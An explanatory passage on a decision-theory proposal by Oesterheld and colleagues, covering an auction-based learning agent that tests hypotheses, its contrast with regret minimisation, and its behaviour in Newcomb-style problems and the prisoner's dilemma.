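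The agent therefore keeps taking the worse bill forever, but less and less often, as with exploration that becomes rarer over time. Testing also has the danger that Demski described for exploration. One hypothesis recommends pressing the button that destroys the world and promises a reward of 1 for doing so. The agent has to test this hypothesis unless its own estimates are almost always 1.

The agent tests an action only when a hypothesis's promised reward is higher than the reward the agent expects. These tests don't need to be random or hard to predict, and the auction uses no random numbers. Each test compares the promised reward with the reward the agent actually received, so the agent doesn't have to estimate the rewards of actions it didn't take.

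This differs from the usual standard for repeated choices, which is to minimise *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and what it would have received from a better alternative. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between two options. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the first option gets 0.5 each time, but its regret is also 0.5 each time because the second would have paid 1. Their theory still recommends the first option, because the agent gets nothing when it tests a hypothesis that recommends the second.

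An agent can keep its average regret low by randomising in a way the environment can't predict, but this may reduce its reward. In a version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes the first option. That option gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and the second gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option receives 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes the second receives 0.25 with no regret.

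Oesterheld and colleagues concede that programs can almost always randomise independently in practice, since an adversary would need to know a program's exact internal state and inputs as well as its code. They still don't want a theory of rationality to depend on this.

If their agent can efficiently identify an option that gives a reward of at least L every time it is taken, the agent's average reward will be at least L in the long run. The agent therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor always foresees this. But in Agent Simulates Predictor, a weak predictor may not foresee when the agent will test taking one box. The agent would then find the closed box empty in those tests, so the guarantee wouldn't apply, and the agent could learn to take both boxes.

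Two of these agents can learn to cooperate when they play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, but they aren't guaranteed to. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play in which each does better than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. With the payoffs used earlier, each player can guarantee itself 1 point by defecting, so mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2 points, is possible. But they could also defect almost all the time and cooperate just often enough to average slightly more than 1 point each.

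The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject the hypothesis every time without testing it, which breaks the second requirement. The extra factor can grow arbitrarily slowly, though, so the auction takes much less computing time than the known algorithm for logical induction. Like that algorithm, it has guarantees only for the long run, so it doesn't help an agent that has to choose between the two bills only once.

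The auction also doesn't assign coherent probabilities to mathematical claims, and Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger criterion could ensure coherence. They conjecture that one could use a logical inductor that chooses randomly or pseudorandomly to build an agent that meets their current criterion.
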